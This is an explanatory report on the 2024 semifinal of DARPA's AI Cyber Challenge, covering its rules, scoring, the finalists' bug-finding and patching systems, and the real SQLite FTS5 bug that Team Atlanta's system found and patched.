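# The 2024 semifinal of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge and its results

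## What did the semifinal ask the competing systems to do?

In the semifinal of the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), about 40 automated systems searched modified copies of five open-source programs for security bugs and tried to repair what they found, with no human help while they ran. Together they found 22 bugs that the organisers had planted and patched 15 of them. They also found one real bug in the database engine SQLite. On 11 August 2024, DARPA, the US defence research agency, named the seven teams that would each receive $2 million and a place in the 2025 final (DARPA, 2024).

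### The competition and its dates

DARPA announced AIxCC in August 2023 as a two-year competition to learn whether AI, and large language models in particular, could help secure the open-source code that banks, utilities and hospitals depend on. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024) notes that most of the code in need of protection is open source and that volunteers often develop it. In Nextgov/FCW's *DARPA edges closer to using AI to expose cyber vulnerabilities* (2024), Andrew Carney, who managed the programme, said that the open-source community has too few resources, given how often its code ends up in power, water and health care systems.

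"Cyber reasoning system" is DARPA's term for a program that finds and patches software vulnerabilities on its own. The term was already used for entries in DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge of 2014–2016. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study by competitors and organisers of AIxCC, traces the newer contest to that earlier one. The 2016 systems worked on compiled programs, all written for the contest and many of them small. AIxCC gave its entrants the source code of large, real programs in C and Java, along with access to commercial language models.

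The health research agency ARPA-H joined as a partner in March 2024. DARPA (2024) presented the partnership as a way to protect medical devices and hospital IT. It also increased the prize pool to $29.5 million: $1 million for each of seven small businesses before the semifinal, $2 million for each of seven semifinal winners, and $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million for the top three in the final. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supplied models and expertise, and the Open Source Security Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, advised on the challenges.

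DARPA released draft scoring rules for comment in December 2023, published the final version on 29 March 2024 and added technical specifications on 19 April. From the end of May, teams could try their systems on practice problems. Finished systems were due on 15 July, and two days later DARPA (2024) reported that it had received nearly 40.

It is less clear when these systems ran. The rules place the semifinal on 8–11 August, during the DEF CON 32 hacker convention in Las Vegas, and on 9 August the security company Trail of Bits (2024), one of the entrants, wrote that it was starting that day. But the organisers had already told SQLite's developers about the real bug on 6 August, writing in *Crash in FTS5 Module* (AIxCC Reporting, 2024) that it had come up "while running the AIxCC competition". So at least the SQLite run took place before the convention opened, and some of what visitors saw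 on the big screens over the weekend was probably a timed release of existing results. DARPA's announcements do not give dates for the other runs.

Sources also disagree on the number of competitors. Zhang and colleagues report 42 entrants, while Nextgov/FCW, working from a DARPA summary, reports 39 teams. The most likely explanation is that three registered teams never submitted a working system. CyberScoop's *DARPA competition shows promise of using AI to find and patch bugs* gives 90 teams, which matches neither count.

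### What a challenge project contained

Each system received the same five challenge projects. A challenge project is a modified copy of a real open-source program, and the organisers chose programs that matter to industry or the public:

- the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, written in C;
- Nginx, a web server, also in C;
- SQLite, a database engine, also in C;
- Jenkins, a Java program that developers use to build and test software automatically;
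- Apache Tika, a Java library that extracts text and other data from files of many formats.

Teams knew from the practice material that Linux and Jenkins would appear, and they had seen Nginx too. SQLite and Tika were new to them, according to Team Atlanta, a finalist with members from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and other institutions. A system tuned to the practice problems still had to handle unfamiliar code.

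The organisers replaced each program's real development history with a substitute, because anyone with the real history could have compared it with the challenge project to see what the organisers had altered. DARPA's *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024) describes the substitute as a series of commits, each of which stores one set of edits. The first commit was very large and contained most of the program. The organisers wrote or adapted the smaller commits that followed. Some of these held harmless code, and others each hid one planted vulnerability, a security bug added on purpose. Only these later commits were in scope. The organisers did not give the systems the number of planted vulnerabilities in a project.

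This arrangement narrowed the search a good deal, since a system could concentrate on the parts of the Linux kernel's roughly 20 million lines that the later commits touched. But it could not ignore the rest, because whether a change is dangerous often depends on code elsewhere. Theori's *Winning the AIxCC Qualification Round* (2024), an account by another finalist, gives the example of an edit that shortens a buffer (a block of memory set aside for data) or removes a length check. Either may be safe, depending on what the surrounding program does.

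Because the organisers had planted the bugs, they knew where each one was and what would trigger it, which made the contest measurable. Fewer than a third of the planted bugs were to derive from existing vulnerabilities. The rest were new, so a language model could not simply recall them from its training data. DARPA also allowed points for real-world bugs, which the organisers had not planted, if they were in the later commits. These would earn the same points as planted bugs, but the organisers would have to judge any patches for them by hand afterwards.

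### One task, step by step

DARPA's first practice example was a known Linux bug from 2021 with the catalogue number CVE-2021-43267. It shows what a system had to deliver.

The bug is in the kernel's code for TIPC, a protocol that machines in a cluster use to exchange messages. One type of message carries an encryption key and states two lengths, the size of the message's data and the size of the key within that data. The kernel reserved memory based on the data size, then copied in as many bytes as the key length specified, without comparing the two. A sender could therefore declare a small message with an oversized key and make the kernel write past the end of the reserved memory. An attacker can sometimes use such a write to take control of a machine.

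A system had to submit a proof of vulnerability, which is an input that triggers the bug. Identifying the faulty lines alone earned no credit. A small program called a harness fed the input into one part of the challenge project. The Linux harness read the input as a list of commands, each of which either sent a network packet or sent the kernel a configuration message. To trigger the TIPC bug, the commands would have to set up the protocol and then send a packet whose key length was too large. In the public attack code that Team Atlanta reproduces, the packet's header allows for 36 bytes plus a key of normal size, but the key-length field holds a number larger than that key size, and the copy overruns by the difference.

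The input then had to trigger a sanitizer, a checker that watches a program as it runs and reports when it does something forbidden, such as reading or writing outside its memory. The system had to name the sanitizer in advance. For an overrun of this sort in the Linux kernel, the natural choice is KASAN, the kernel's own address checker. If a different sanitizer fired, or none did, the organisers' server rejected the submission.

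In C this test is fairly clear, because a program should never write outside its memory. Java prevents most such errors by design, so the checkers there have to look for behaviour that is only sometimes wrong. Team Atlanta gives the example of Jenkins, which is designed to run commands, so a command running there could be a feature or an attack. The organisers defined what counted as a bug by adopting the sanitizers of Jazzer, an existing testing tool for Java. Team Atlanta had been preparing to look for web vulnerabilities in Jenkins, such as cross-site scripting, but moved its effort elsewhere once it learned which sanitizers would be used.

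The system also had to name the bug-inducing commit, the recorded change that introduced the bug. Given an input that triggers the bug, a program can find this commit automatically. It rebuilds the project as it stood halfway through the history, tries the input, and repeats the search in whichever half must contain the change. With 64 commits, that takes about six rebuilds. DARPA had earlier planned to ask for the type of bug, using a standard catalogue called the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), but its categories overlap. As Team Atlanta notes, the TIPC bug could be classed as a heap-based buffer overflow, an out-of-bounds write or improper input validation, depending on whether one describes the symptom or the cause. No commit held more than one planted vulnerability, so a commit's unique identifier was enough to specify the bug.

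Once the server had accepted the discovery, the system could submit a patch. Linux's developers fixed the TIPC bug by adding two checks before the copy. The first checks that the message is large enough to hold a key, and the second checks that the stated key length agrees with the message size and stays below a maximum. A system's patch could differ from the official one, but it had to apply to the latest version of the code, and the patched program had to build and then pass tests that the competitors could not see. Some tests used inputs that had triggered the bug, and others exercised the program's ordinary functions. A patch that failed any of these tests scored zero.

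The hidden tests were meant to catch patches that stopped a crash by breaking something else. Under DARPA's guide, grounds for disqualification included fixing a memory-release error by deleting every instruction to release memory, and switching off the sanitizer. Subtler failures included a patch from Team Atlanta's system that stopped the crash and passed the public tests supplied with the project but failed the private tests. The system could not learn this during the run because the server reported only whether a patch applied and built. DARPA did not check whether patches introduced new vulnerabilities.

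A system could not submit a patch without an accepted proof of vulnerability, even if it had read the code correctly and knew the fix. According to CyberScoop, the proof was required to show that a bug was real and not a language model's hallucination. Theori, a company that audits code, thought the requirement practical, since an input that triggers the bug saves analysts from chasing false alarms. Team Atlanta had expected a contest in which language models would read code and reason about it. Its members argued that the rule discouraged this use, because finding an input that triggers a bug is much harder than spotting the bug. The rule favoured fuzzing, which means running a program on very many automatically varied inputs until one makes it fail, because the input that causes the failure also proves the bug.

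Both arguments seem right. The rule made the results easy to trust, but it hid how many bugs the systems had noticed and could not trigger. It also made the patching score depend on the ability to find bugs, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a design flaw that the organisers corrected for the final.

### Limits on time, money and models

Each system had four hours per challenge project and $100 of credit for queries to language models. It ran on three machines, each with 64 virtual processors and 256 gigabytes of memory. It had no internet access except through a relay to the model providers, so each team had to include every tool it needed in its submission. By the final, the budget had grown to $1,000 or more per challenge, according to Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC’s Finals with Buttercup* (2025).

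DARPA limited teams to a list of permitted models, which included OpenAI's GPT-4o (May 2024 version), Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024), Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and older and cheaper models from the same companies. The list appears in DARPA's instructions to competitors, which Theori later published on GitHub with its semifinal code. Teams could not use models they had trained or adjusted themselves, because DARPA wanted to measure what general-purpose models could contribute and to keep a team with more computing power from gaining an edge. Team Atlanta had spent part of the winter adjusting models on a collection of past bugs and their fixes, but could not use that work in the semifinal.

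A hundred dollars did not cover much model use on the larger projects. Theori calculated that feeding the whole Linux kernel once through Claude 3 Haiku, the cheapest model available, would cost about $130. At Haiku's price of $0.25 per million tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), that is roughly 520 million tokens. The instructions also capped each system's use of Haiku at 100,000 tokens a minute, or 24 million in four hours, which is less than 5% of the kernel. A system therefore could not show a model all the code and ask for the bugs, however good the model was, and had to choose which parts to show.

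Every project also got the same four hours, although the kernel is about a hundred times the size of Tika and takes far longer to build and start. Team Atlanta later asked for more time on the larger programs. Trail of Bits thought looser limits would have let systems find deeper bugs, so the semifinal's totals are a better measure of what the tools could find in quick, cheap searches than of the most they could do.

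### How the points added up

DARPA's guide gives the score as a product of three terms:

Team Score = DM × AM × f

Here f counts the bugs that a system found and patched, DM is a multiplier for diversity and AM is a multiplier for accuracy. The count works as follows:

f = α · log10(1 + discoveries / α) + β · patches

Every accepted discovery counts as one, and so does every successful patch, however hard the bug. Each patch is worth a fixed β, but discoveries are counted inside a logarithm, so each adds less than the one before. If α were 10, for instance, a system's first discovery would add 0.41 to f and its tenth only 0.22. DARPA wanted to give repair more weight because it thought this would help people adopt the systems after the competition. In its report on the results, Trail of Bits (2024) put the value of a patch at roughly three times that of a discovery.

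The diversity multiplier depends on how many CWE classes a system covered:

DM = 1 + log10(1 + classes found) / (2 · log10(1 + all classes)) + log10(1 + classes patched) / (2 · log10(1 + all classes))

One bug is enough to get credit for its class. Suppose there are seven classes, as in the guide's example, and a system finds bugs in four of them and patches bugs in two. The part for discovery is log10(5) divided by twice log10(8), or 0.39. The part for patching is log10(3) over the same number, or 0.26. DM is then about 1.65, against a maximum of 2 for a system that finds and patches bugs in every class. If the same system had found and patched all its bugs in a single class, DM would be 1.33, and its score would be about a fifth lower for the same amount of work. In the semifinal, AIxCC grouped the results into eight categories, four for C, such as out-of-bounds access and use of memory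 after its release, and four for Java, such as path traversal and command injection. A system that could handle only one of the two languages could get credit in only four of the eight.

The accuracy multiplier shrinks as the server rejects submissions:

AM = φ · σ((δ − rejected) / μ)

σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that falls here from near 1 to near 0 as rejections increase. δ is the number of rejections at the curve's midpoint, μ sets how steeply the curve drops, and φ scales it so that a system with no rejections keeps its full score. With invented values of δ = 10 and μ = 2, five rejections would reduce a system's score by about 7%, ten by half, and fifteen by more than 90%. Rejections included false discoveries, duplicates of a bug the system had already reported, and failed patches. A second patch for the same bug also counted against the system, even if it was better,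 but badly formatted submissions did not.

DARPA's guide gives no values for the five constants, so nobody can use it to recompute a team's score or say exactly when a doubtful submission was worth the risk. Teams still had clear reasons to patch any bug they found, to look for a new kind of bug before another of the same kind, and to test a patch thoroughly before submitting it, since the server would not report a failure and a second attempt carried a penalty. DARPA expected teams to submit guesses to see which ones the server accepted, and it designed the accuracy multiplier to punish this. Guessing would have been a poor strategy under almost any choice of constants. If two teams tied at the cut-off, the one with more successful patches would advance.

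To win a prize, a system had to rank high and beat a baseline of publicly available tools. According to AIxCC, the seven finalists had to find vulnerabilities in more than one class. They also had to agree to publish their systems as open-source software after the final.

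## How did the systems work, and what did they find and patch?

According to DARPA, the competing systems found 22 planted vulnerabilities and patched 15 of them, 11 in C code and four in Java. These totals count each bug once, no matter how many systems found it, so a single system may have done much worse than the field as a whole.

DARPA did not announce in August 2024 how many bugs it had planted. A year later, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, a set of slides from the final, Carney compared the totals with 59, which gives 37% found and 25% patched. The column is headed "59 Challenges", but the semifinal had only five challenge projects, so 59 is most likely the number of planted vulnerabilities. *Two-year Recap*, by lkmidas (2025), a member of the finalist team 42-b3yond-6ug, gives the same number for the bugs planted across all five projects and credits it to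 official write-ups. The size is also plausible because the security blogger roundofthree, who studied whether an attacker could exploit the planted Nginx bugs, discusses one numbered 17.

On that reading, the systems missed 37 bugs. They were better at patching bugs than at finding them. A system could patch only bugs it had already triggered, and together the systems patched 15 of the 22 they triggered, or 68%.

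Carney also gives an average time to patch of two hours, half the time allowed for a project, but does not say when the timing began. If it began when a system received the project, most of the two hours was probably spent finding the bug. Team Atlanta's *Autonomously Uncovering and Fixing a Hidden Vulnerability in SQLite3* reports that the team's system needed only about 15 minutes to build the program and to write and check its patch for the real SQLite bug.

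CyberScoop's figure of 90 competing teams probably refers to an earlier stage, since The Record's *DARPA awards $14 million to semifinal winners of AI code review competition* reports that the field shrank from more than 90 teams to 39 before the semifinal. The dates are also consistent with three of 42 teams dropping out late, since Trail of Bits wrote of 42 teams on 9 August 2024 and 39 after the results, although Trail of Bits (2025) again gives 42.

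### Results by project and type of bug

Carney said in DARPA's announcement that the systems had found vulnerabilities in all five projects and patched some in four, but he did not name the fifth. The software security specialist David A. Wheeler (2024) described DARPA's chart of the results on the oss-security mailing list. He wrote that the tools had found and fixed many of the bugs in Nginx and a few in all but one of the other projects, and had struggled with the Linux kernel. The project without a patch was therefore almost certainly the kernel.

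Team Atlanta went further and wrote, a week after the event, that none of the systems "functioned properly" on the kernel. That seems to contradict Carney, who counted at least one discovery there, but both statements may be compatible. A competitor, lkmidas, recalls that 42-b3yond-6ug was the only team to find a kernel bug. One find and no patch would fit Carney's numbers and Wheeler's description, and a competitor could fairly call that result a failure. Team Atlanta also had limited information. Its members complained that teams could see little of how the systems were doing, and they did not know how their own had behaved on the kernel, where they had spent most of their engineering effort. Their system could find and patch the TIPC bug from the practice material.

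If the kernel had no patches, all 11 C patches were in Nginx and SQLite. The four Java patches were in Jenkins and Tika, at least one in each. Wheeler's description suggests that Nginx had most of the C patches. Nginx may also have had more bugs to find. If the organisers numbered the bugs consecutively, at least 17 of the 59 were in Nginx. The teams had also been able to practise on it.

AIxCC divided the finalists' results by type of bug. The four classes for C were:

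- out-of-bounds reads and writes;
- integer overflow, in which the result of a calculation is too large for the space that stores it;
- use of memory after its release;
- null pointer dereference, in which a program follows a reference that leads nowhere.

The four for Java were:

- path traversal, in which an input makes the program open files outside the intended folder;
- command injection, in which an input makes it run commands of the attacker's choice;
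- unsafe deserialization, in which it rebuilds objects from data that an attacker controls;
- server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests on the attacker's behalf.

To reach the final, a team had to find bugs in at least two classes. 42-b3yond-6ug found bugs in four of the eight classes and patched bugs in two, according to lkmidas. Theori says its system covered the most classes.

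Virtualization Review (2025) notes that DARPA's chart of the finalists shows much better results for C than for Java. The four Java patches do not give a success rate without the number of Java bugs among the 59, but the teams' own accounts also suggest weaker results on Java. Trail of Bits' *Buckle Up, Buttercup* (2025) lists better testing and handling of Java among the lessons of the semifinal. Team Atlanta's Java system struggled with Tika, and the team suspected that this was partly because Tika opens documents embedded in other documents.

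The bugs also help explain the gap. A fuzzer can trigger an out-of-bounds write in C by accident, just by making a field longer. Team Atlanta describes one planted Jenkins bug, a backdoor that ran an operating-system command only when the input met specific conditions that random variation rarely meets. The Java sanitizers could also require specific input. An input triggers Jazzer's check for one kind of unsafe class loading only if it contains the exact class name "jaz.Zer".

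### The seven finalists

DARPA listed the seven winners of the $2 million prizes in alphabetical order, without scores.

| Team | Background | System |
|---|---|---|
| 42-b3yond-6ug | Northwestern University and partner universities | BugBuster |
| all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain | Academic team | FuzzingBrain |
| Lacrosse | Industry team | Lacrosse |
| Shellphish | Hacker group with members at Arizona State, Purdue and UC Santa Barbara | ARTIPHISHELL |
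| Team Atlanta | Georgia Tech, Samsung Research, KAIST, POSTECH and others | Atlantis |
| Theori | Security company | Robo Duck |
| Trail of Bits | Security company | Buttercup |

Theori says Robo Duck took first place among all submissions and earned the most "achievements", which went to the first system to find each bug and the first to patch it. Achievements were the only results on the public leaderboard during the event. Trail of Bits reports that Buttercup was first to patch six bugs and first to discover three. Team Atlanta says its system was first to discover five and first to patch one. If all three accounts are right, Theori earned at least ten achievements, since Buttercup earned nine.

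Achievements don't reliably indicate the ranking, though, because a system that found a bug an hour after another system did earned the same points but no achievement. Trail of Bits wrote that it did not know the final scores or how many teams had found the same bugs. Theori may have learned its rank from the organisers, but DARPA's announcement does not confirm it.

### How the systems worked

Theori, Team Atlanta, Trail of Bits and a member of 42-b3yond-6ug have each described their semifinal systems, which followed much the same outline. A fuzzer looked for an input that triggered a sanitizer. The system traced the crash to a commit, gave a language model the relevant code and asked it for a fix. It then rebuilt the program and reran the crashing input and the public tests. The teams differed mainly in how they used language models before the first crash.

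That stage depends heavily on how a fuzzer works. A modern fuzzer records which parts of the program each input reaches, then keeps and varies the inputs that reach new code. Its starting inputs, called seeds, matter a lot, because a fuzzer that begins with random bytes can spend hours producing inputs that fail the program's first check of the file format.

Nineteen Trail of Bits engineers built Buttercup in three months, splitting the problem into parts and using whichever technique suited each. Buttercup searched for bugs with conventional fuzzing, starting from seeds written by language models. The team used fuzzing and conventional tests, rather than the models' answers alone, to decide whether a suspected bug was real. Another component identified the commit that introduced the bug and collected the code needed for a patch. Several language-model agents, which work in steps and react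 to the results, then wrote the patch and revised it as builds and tests failed or succeeded. Buttercup's achievements suggest that it was better at patching bugs than at finding them. The team later thought that seeds written for particular classes of bug might have improved discovery.

The two employees Theori assigned to the contest submitted their proposal at the end of April 2024, heard in May that DARPA had accepted it, and wrote the code by July, "hastily" according to Theori's notes to the published code. Theori's system, Robo Duck, used language models to strengthen static analysis, which examines code without running it, and dynamic analysis, which observes the program as it runs.

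Theori rejected the two simplest ways of using a model. Showing the model the whole program was too expensive for a project the size of the kernel, and models become less accurate as their input approaches its maximum length. Showing it each commit separately was cheap but left out the surrounding code. Theori lists narrower jobs that a model can do well: writing test inputs or more specific harnesses, sorting crashes, and editing the source code to remove obstacles that stop the fuzzer. Theori does not report which of these jobs led to its finds.

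Patching was much harder than Theori had expected. If the model had to return a whole file, it could run out of room, and it often accidentally changed code it was supposed to copy exactly. Robo Duck could catch some of these errors by compiling the patch and running the public tests and the crashing inputs, but it could not check the private tests. Passing the public tests did not guarantee that a patch would be accepted, as Team Atlanta's rejected patch showed, so a system had to work out for itself which behaviour the program's owners would want to keep.

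Team Atlanta changed its design more than once before the semifinal. It started preparing in October 2023 with language models that read code, and within about five months an early version, Skynet, did surprisingly well on the team's own benchmark. Then the organisers required teams to supply an input that triggers the bug, and Team Atlanta turned to fuzzing. The team had also expected to need a language model to work out how to build and run each unfamiliar project, but much of that work became unnecessary in June 2024, when the organisers settled on standard harness formats for the C and Java programs. According to Team Atlanta, the resulting system did relatively well on SQLite.

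42-b3yond-6ug relied on conventional tools to find bugs. lkmidas describes its system, BugBuster, as a fixed cluster of three machines that ran static analysis, separate fuzzers for C, Java and the kernel, and a language-model agent for patches. Northwestern Engineering's *Safeguarding Critical Software Infrastructure through Novel AI Systems* adds that the components worked in parallel without a central controller. For the kernel, the team used Syzkaller, an existing fuzzer that generates sequences of requests to the operating system. lkmidas analysed the kernel harnesses to work out how their inputs should be structured. This may be why BugBuster found a kernel bug when the others did not, but he does not say which component found it.

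BugBuster also achieved nothing on one or two of the five projects. The team's logs showed that build errors it had never tested for stopped the system before it could do any useful work. Theori had worried about such failures because nobody could restart a system during the run, so it designed Robo Duck to continue with the best partial result when something went wrong. Rushed engineering therefore probably explains some of the 37 missed bugs better than their difficulty does.

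Less is known about the other three semifinal systems. ASU News' *Jackpot! ASU hackers win $2M at Vegas AI competition* (2024) says that ARTIPHISHELL analyses code, corrects it and tests it again. Purdue University (2024) calls it "LLM-based", but neither source explains how the system divided the work. Zhang and colleagues describe FuzzingBrain and Lacrosse as they were in the final. AIxCC's *Open Source Archive* links to the code for the semifinal versions of all seven systems.

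### How much the language models contributed

Carney said after the semifinal that "AI systems" could both identify and patch vulnerabilities. The systems combined language models with existing methods of program analysis, as he told The Record he had intended. The results do not separate the contributions of the two.

The case for the language models is strongest in patching. All four detailed accounts describe models writing the patches, and conventional tools are a weak alternative. In June 2024, Google tried a mostly non-AI system on DARPA's practice challenges, which repaired bugs by undoing the commits that had introduced them. Because such a commit can also contain changes the program needs, the method restores parts of it in different combinations until the bug stays away and the tests pass. Google called this brute force and expected it to fail on subtler fixes. It might still have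 worked on some of the planted bugs, since each arrived in its own commit, so a language model may not have been necessary for all 15 patches. The method would have been less useful on the real SQLite bug, which no planted commit had introduced. Team Atlanta's agents produced a patch for that bug.

The role of language models in finding bugs is harder to judge, and Team Atlanta's own statements about it conflict. In its post on the SQLite bug, Team Atlanta called Atlantis an end-to-end system based on language models and described prompts that imitate the habits of the team's human code auditors. In its announcement after the semifinal, it wrote that with a baseline system running, it was time to explore "the possibility of incorporating LLMs". The team's leader, Taesoo Kim, later supported the second account, saying on OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026) that the team had found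 its semifinal bugs with traditional tools and that its motto on language models had been "don't touch those areas".

Kim dates the team's change of mind about language models to around the semifinal. The team had been testing models on code in which it replaced meaningful names with meaningless words, and newer models could follow such code where earlier ones had lost track of what it did. His account of sceptics becoming believers is slightly too simple, since the team had begun with ambitious plans for language models and had been pleased with Skynet. But he and the announcement agree about the semifinal. Atlantis most likely found its bugs mainly by fuzzing and used language models mainly to patch them, so "LLM-based" describes only half of the system well.

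Google's trial also shows how far fuzzing could go without language models. Google could easily fuzz the ordinary C and Java programs because they used the same interface as its existing tools. The kernel was much harder. Google ran it inside a virtual machine and adapted a general-purpose fuzzer to track which kernel code each input reached. Even after hours, the fuzzer could not easily find the TIPC bug unless it began with seeds close to the input that triggered it, because the input format was complicated and each attempt was slow. Google suggested that a language model could read the harness and write better seeds, much as Buttercup's models did.

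The kernel was therefore the project where language models could have helped most with finding bugs, and it was also where the teams did worst. The one team that reports finding a bug there used a language model only for patches, according to lkmidas. On the other four projects, better seeds may well have saved time. No team's account compares its system with and without language models, so the size of that benefit is unknown.

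## What was the real bug found in SQLite?

The bug was a missing check in SQLite's text-search code. SQLite crashed if someone set up a search index and named an option without giving it a value. Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, found the bug while analysing the SQLite challenge project. Team Atlanta says no other competitor found a real bug.

SQLite is a database engine that runs inside an application and keeps its data in an ordinary file, with no separate server. FTS5 is its module for full-text search. To use it, a developer creates a virtual table, which is a table that a module manages, and FTS5 indexes its text.

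FTS5 builds the index by cutting the text into pieces called tokens. The developer can choose among four built-in tokenizers. One of them, the trigram tokenizer, makes a token of every three consecutive characters, so "index" becomes "ind", "nde" and "dex". This lets people search for part of a word.

### How the crash happened

The trigram tokenizer has two options. One, `case_sensitive`, controls whether capital and small letters count as different, and the other, `remove_diacritics`, controls whether accents matter. Each takes a number, so a developer would write `case_sensitive 1`. SQLite puts these words in a list in which names and values alternate, and a function reads the list two entries at a time. In simplified form, its loop was:

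```
for (i = 0; i < nArg; i += 2) {
    zArg = azArg[i+1];
    ...
}
```

Here `azArg` is the list, `nArg` is the number of entries and `zArg` is the value of the current option. With `case_sensitive 1` there are two entries, and the function reads entry 0 as the name and entry 1 as the value. The following statement leaves out the value:

```
CREATE VIRTUAL TABLE t USING fts5(s, tokenize='trigram case_sensitive');
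```

Now `nArg` is 1. The loop still runs once, because 0 is less than 1, and reads entry 1, which is one place past the end of the list. This is an off-by-one error.

SQLite had reserved more memory than the list needed and filled it with zeros, so the function read a zero. Each entry in the list is a pointer, the address where the actual text is stored, and a pointer of zero (a null pointer) doesn't point to any text. The program crashed when the function tried to read the first character of the value.

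The spare memory also explains why the bug showed up as a null pointer dereference, one of the semifinal's four bug classes for C, rather than an out-of-bounds read. The mistaken read stayed inside a block that SQLite had reserved, so a memory checker could not detect the bug until the function used the null pointer.

The bug was minor. An attacker who could run the statement could crash the whole application, because SQLite runs inside it. But the faulty code wrote nothing and read only a zero, so it offered no obvious way to steal data or take control. Someone who can already run their own SQL statements can often do more harm in simpler ways. Team Atlanta conceded that human researchers might consider the bug trivial. A year later, it called the bug a "0-day vulnerability". That is fair because SQLite's developers had not known about the bug, but the term does not indicate how dangerous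 a bug is.

### Stopping the crash and fixing the cause

The null pointer caused the crash, but the underlying fault was that the function never checked whether the options came in pairs. Team Atlanta believes a perfect patch has to address the pairing. The team compared several patches on that basis, starting with two that language models wrote from a single simple prompt. The prompt included the crash logs, the triggering statements and the code of the faulty function, so the models did not have to search for the bug.

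Claude 3.5 Sonnet added a null-pointer check to the code that handles each option. SQLite would then return an error instead of crashing, but the function would still read past the end of the list. The patch would work only because the memory there held a zero. If a later version of SQLite stopped clearing that memory, the function could read leftover data as an address and crash again.

GPT-4o's patch compared the position of the value with the length of the list, which is closer to the cause. Its weakness is that the function reads the value before checking whether there is one, so the out-of-bounds read remains, although the function no longer uses the result. Team Atlanta writes that the patch protects only `case_sensitive` and misses `remove_diacritics`, but in the printed code the new test comes before the code for both options, and a missing value leads to an error for either one.

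Atlantis's own patch, produced in the 15-minute run, makes the same comparison before the read. If the value is missing, the function returns an error without touching the list. This prevents both the crash and the stray read for both options.

All three patches would probably have passed tests like those in the semifinal, because each stops the crash and rerunning the input does not expose a stray read that no sanitizer reports. A score based on such tests could not have distinguished Claude's patch from Atlantis's, even though only one of them depends on a value happening to be zero.

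SQLite's creator, D. Richard Hipp, committed the official fix on 6 August 2024. He ended the loop one entry earlier, so that it reads only complete pairs, and added a check after the loop for a leftover entry. He made the same changes to two other tokenizers, ascii and unicode61, which contain similar loops. Team Atlanta saw this as a strength of human developers, who remember where else in their code a pattern occurs. The extra changes were unnecessary, though, because both tokenizers already rejected an odd number of arguments at the start.

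The maintainers later removed the extra changes and gave the trigram tokenizer the same opening check, which returns an error if the number of arguments is odd. This has the same effect for users as Atlantis's patch, but it is better for developers because the rule is in one place and matches the neighbouring code.

The maintainers also added tests. Debian's *fts5tokenizer2.test* (2023), a copy of one of SQLite's test files, has eight new ones dated 6 August 2024. They check that all four tokenizers return an error when given an invalid option called `none`, with or without a value. The old trigram code would have passed its two tests because it rejected unknown option names without using the value, so these tests would not catch the original crash if it came back.

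### How SQLite learned of the bug

The competition's organisers, not Team Atlanta, reported the bug on SQLite's public forum on 6 August, under the name AIxCC Reporting. They wrote that it was present in SQLite's latest code as of 31 July. This mattered because the challenge project was a modified copy of SQLite, and the organisers could have introduced the bug by accident.

Their post included two statements that crashed SQLite. It suggested fixing the bug by checking for an even number of arguments, as the ascii and unicode61 tokenizers did. The maintainers ended up using the fix proposed in the first report.

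Hipp's first version came just over an hour after the post, if the forum's timestamps are in UTC. The next day, a forum user reported that the statements also crashed SQLite's command-line tool on Windows. By 8 August, another user had confirmed that the development version now returned an error.

SQLite released the fix in version 3.46.1 on 13 August. In the release notes, SQLite (2024) describes it only as "improved robustness" in reading the tokenizer's arguments. Debian's copy of *fts5_tokenize.c* from that version still has the shortened loop, so the simpler check reached users in a later release.

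For a week before a corrected release was available, anyone could read on a public forum how to crash SQLite. This would have been a poor way to disclose a more dangerous bug, but the risk here was small, and DARPA reported that the disclosure followed SQLite's own guidelines. The forum post does not credit a team, but *AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) semi-final results from DEF CON 32 (2024)* (Wheeler, 2024) names Team Atlanta as the finder, as does its rival Trail of Bits.

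### Whether it earned points

The SQLite bug probably did not help Team Atlanta win its $2 million prize. The team links the two at the start of its post, but explains in a footnote that previously unknown bugs did not count and that it qualified with planted ones.

The footnote is too strong as a general statement of the rules, because DARPA's scoring guide allowed points for real-world bugs in the later commits. This bug was probably in the first commit, which contained most of SQLite's own code. It could conceivably have been in a later commit, since the organisers based some of those on SQLite's real history, but then it should have been eligible for points and the footnote would be hard to explain.

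The find may even have hurt Team Atlanta slightly. If Atlantis submitted the bug and the server rejected it, the rejection would have counted against the system's accuracy. Real-world bugs could help break a tie for a place in the final, but only if the tied teams had the same number of successful patches. Nothing suggests that this tiebreaker was used.

DARPA announced that the systems had found the bug but did not mention a patch for it. The organisers would have judged a patch only if the server had verified the discovery. Atlantis's patch is therefore better evidence of the system's ability to write patches than of its score.

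### Which part of Atlantis found it

Team Atlanta's post on the bug describes Atlantis in general terms and does not name the component that produced the crashing input. Hanqing Zhao, who wrote the post, told Georgia Tech in November 2024 that the find was "entirely autonomous" and showed the potential of generative AI. The search was plausibly autonomous, although people then checked the bug against current SQLite and reported it. The claim about generative AI needs more support, since a fuzzer could also have found the bug autonomously. Georgia Tech's article is little help here because it mistakenly calls Atlantis a language model.

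A fuzzer is more likely than a language model to have found the bug, given Taesoo Kim's later statement about the team's use of traditional tools. The bug also suits fuzzing, because a fuzzer that starts from a valid statement containing `case_sensitive 1` only has to delete the last character to trigger it. The statements on the forum have a space after the option's name, where the value would have been. This is only weak evidence of such a deletion, since the organisers may have rewritten the input before posting it. A language model could also have helped by writing the valid statement that the fuzzer varied.

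### How new the find was

If a fuzzer found the SQLite bug, the discovery was fairly ordinary. OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuous fuzzing of open-source projects, has found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities since 2016, according to *ATLANTIS*, Team Atlanta's technical report on its system for the final (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025). It was more unusual for the same unattended system to also write a sound patch, for a program its developers had not known it would face.

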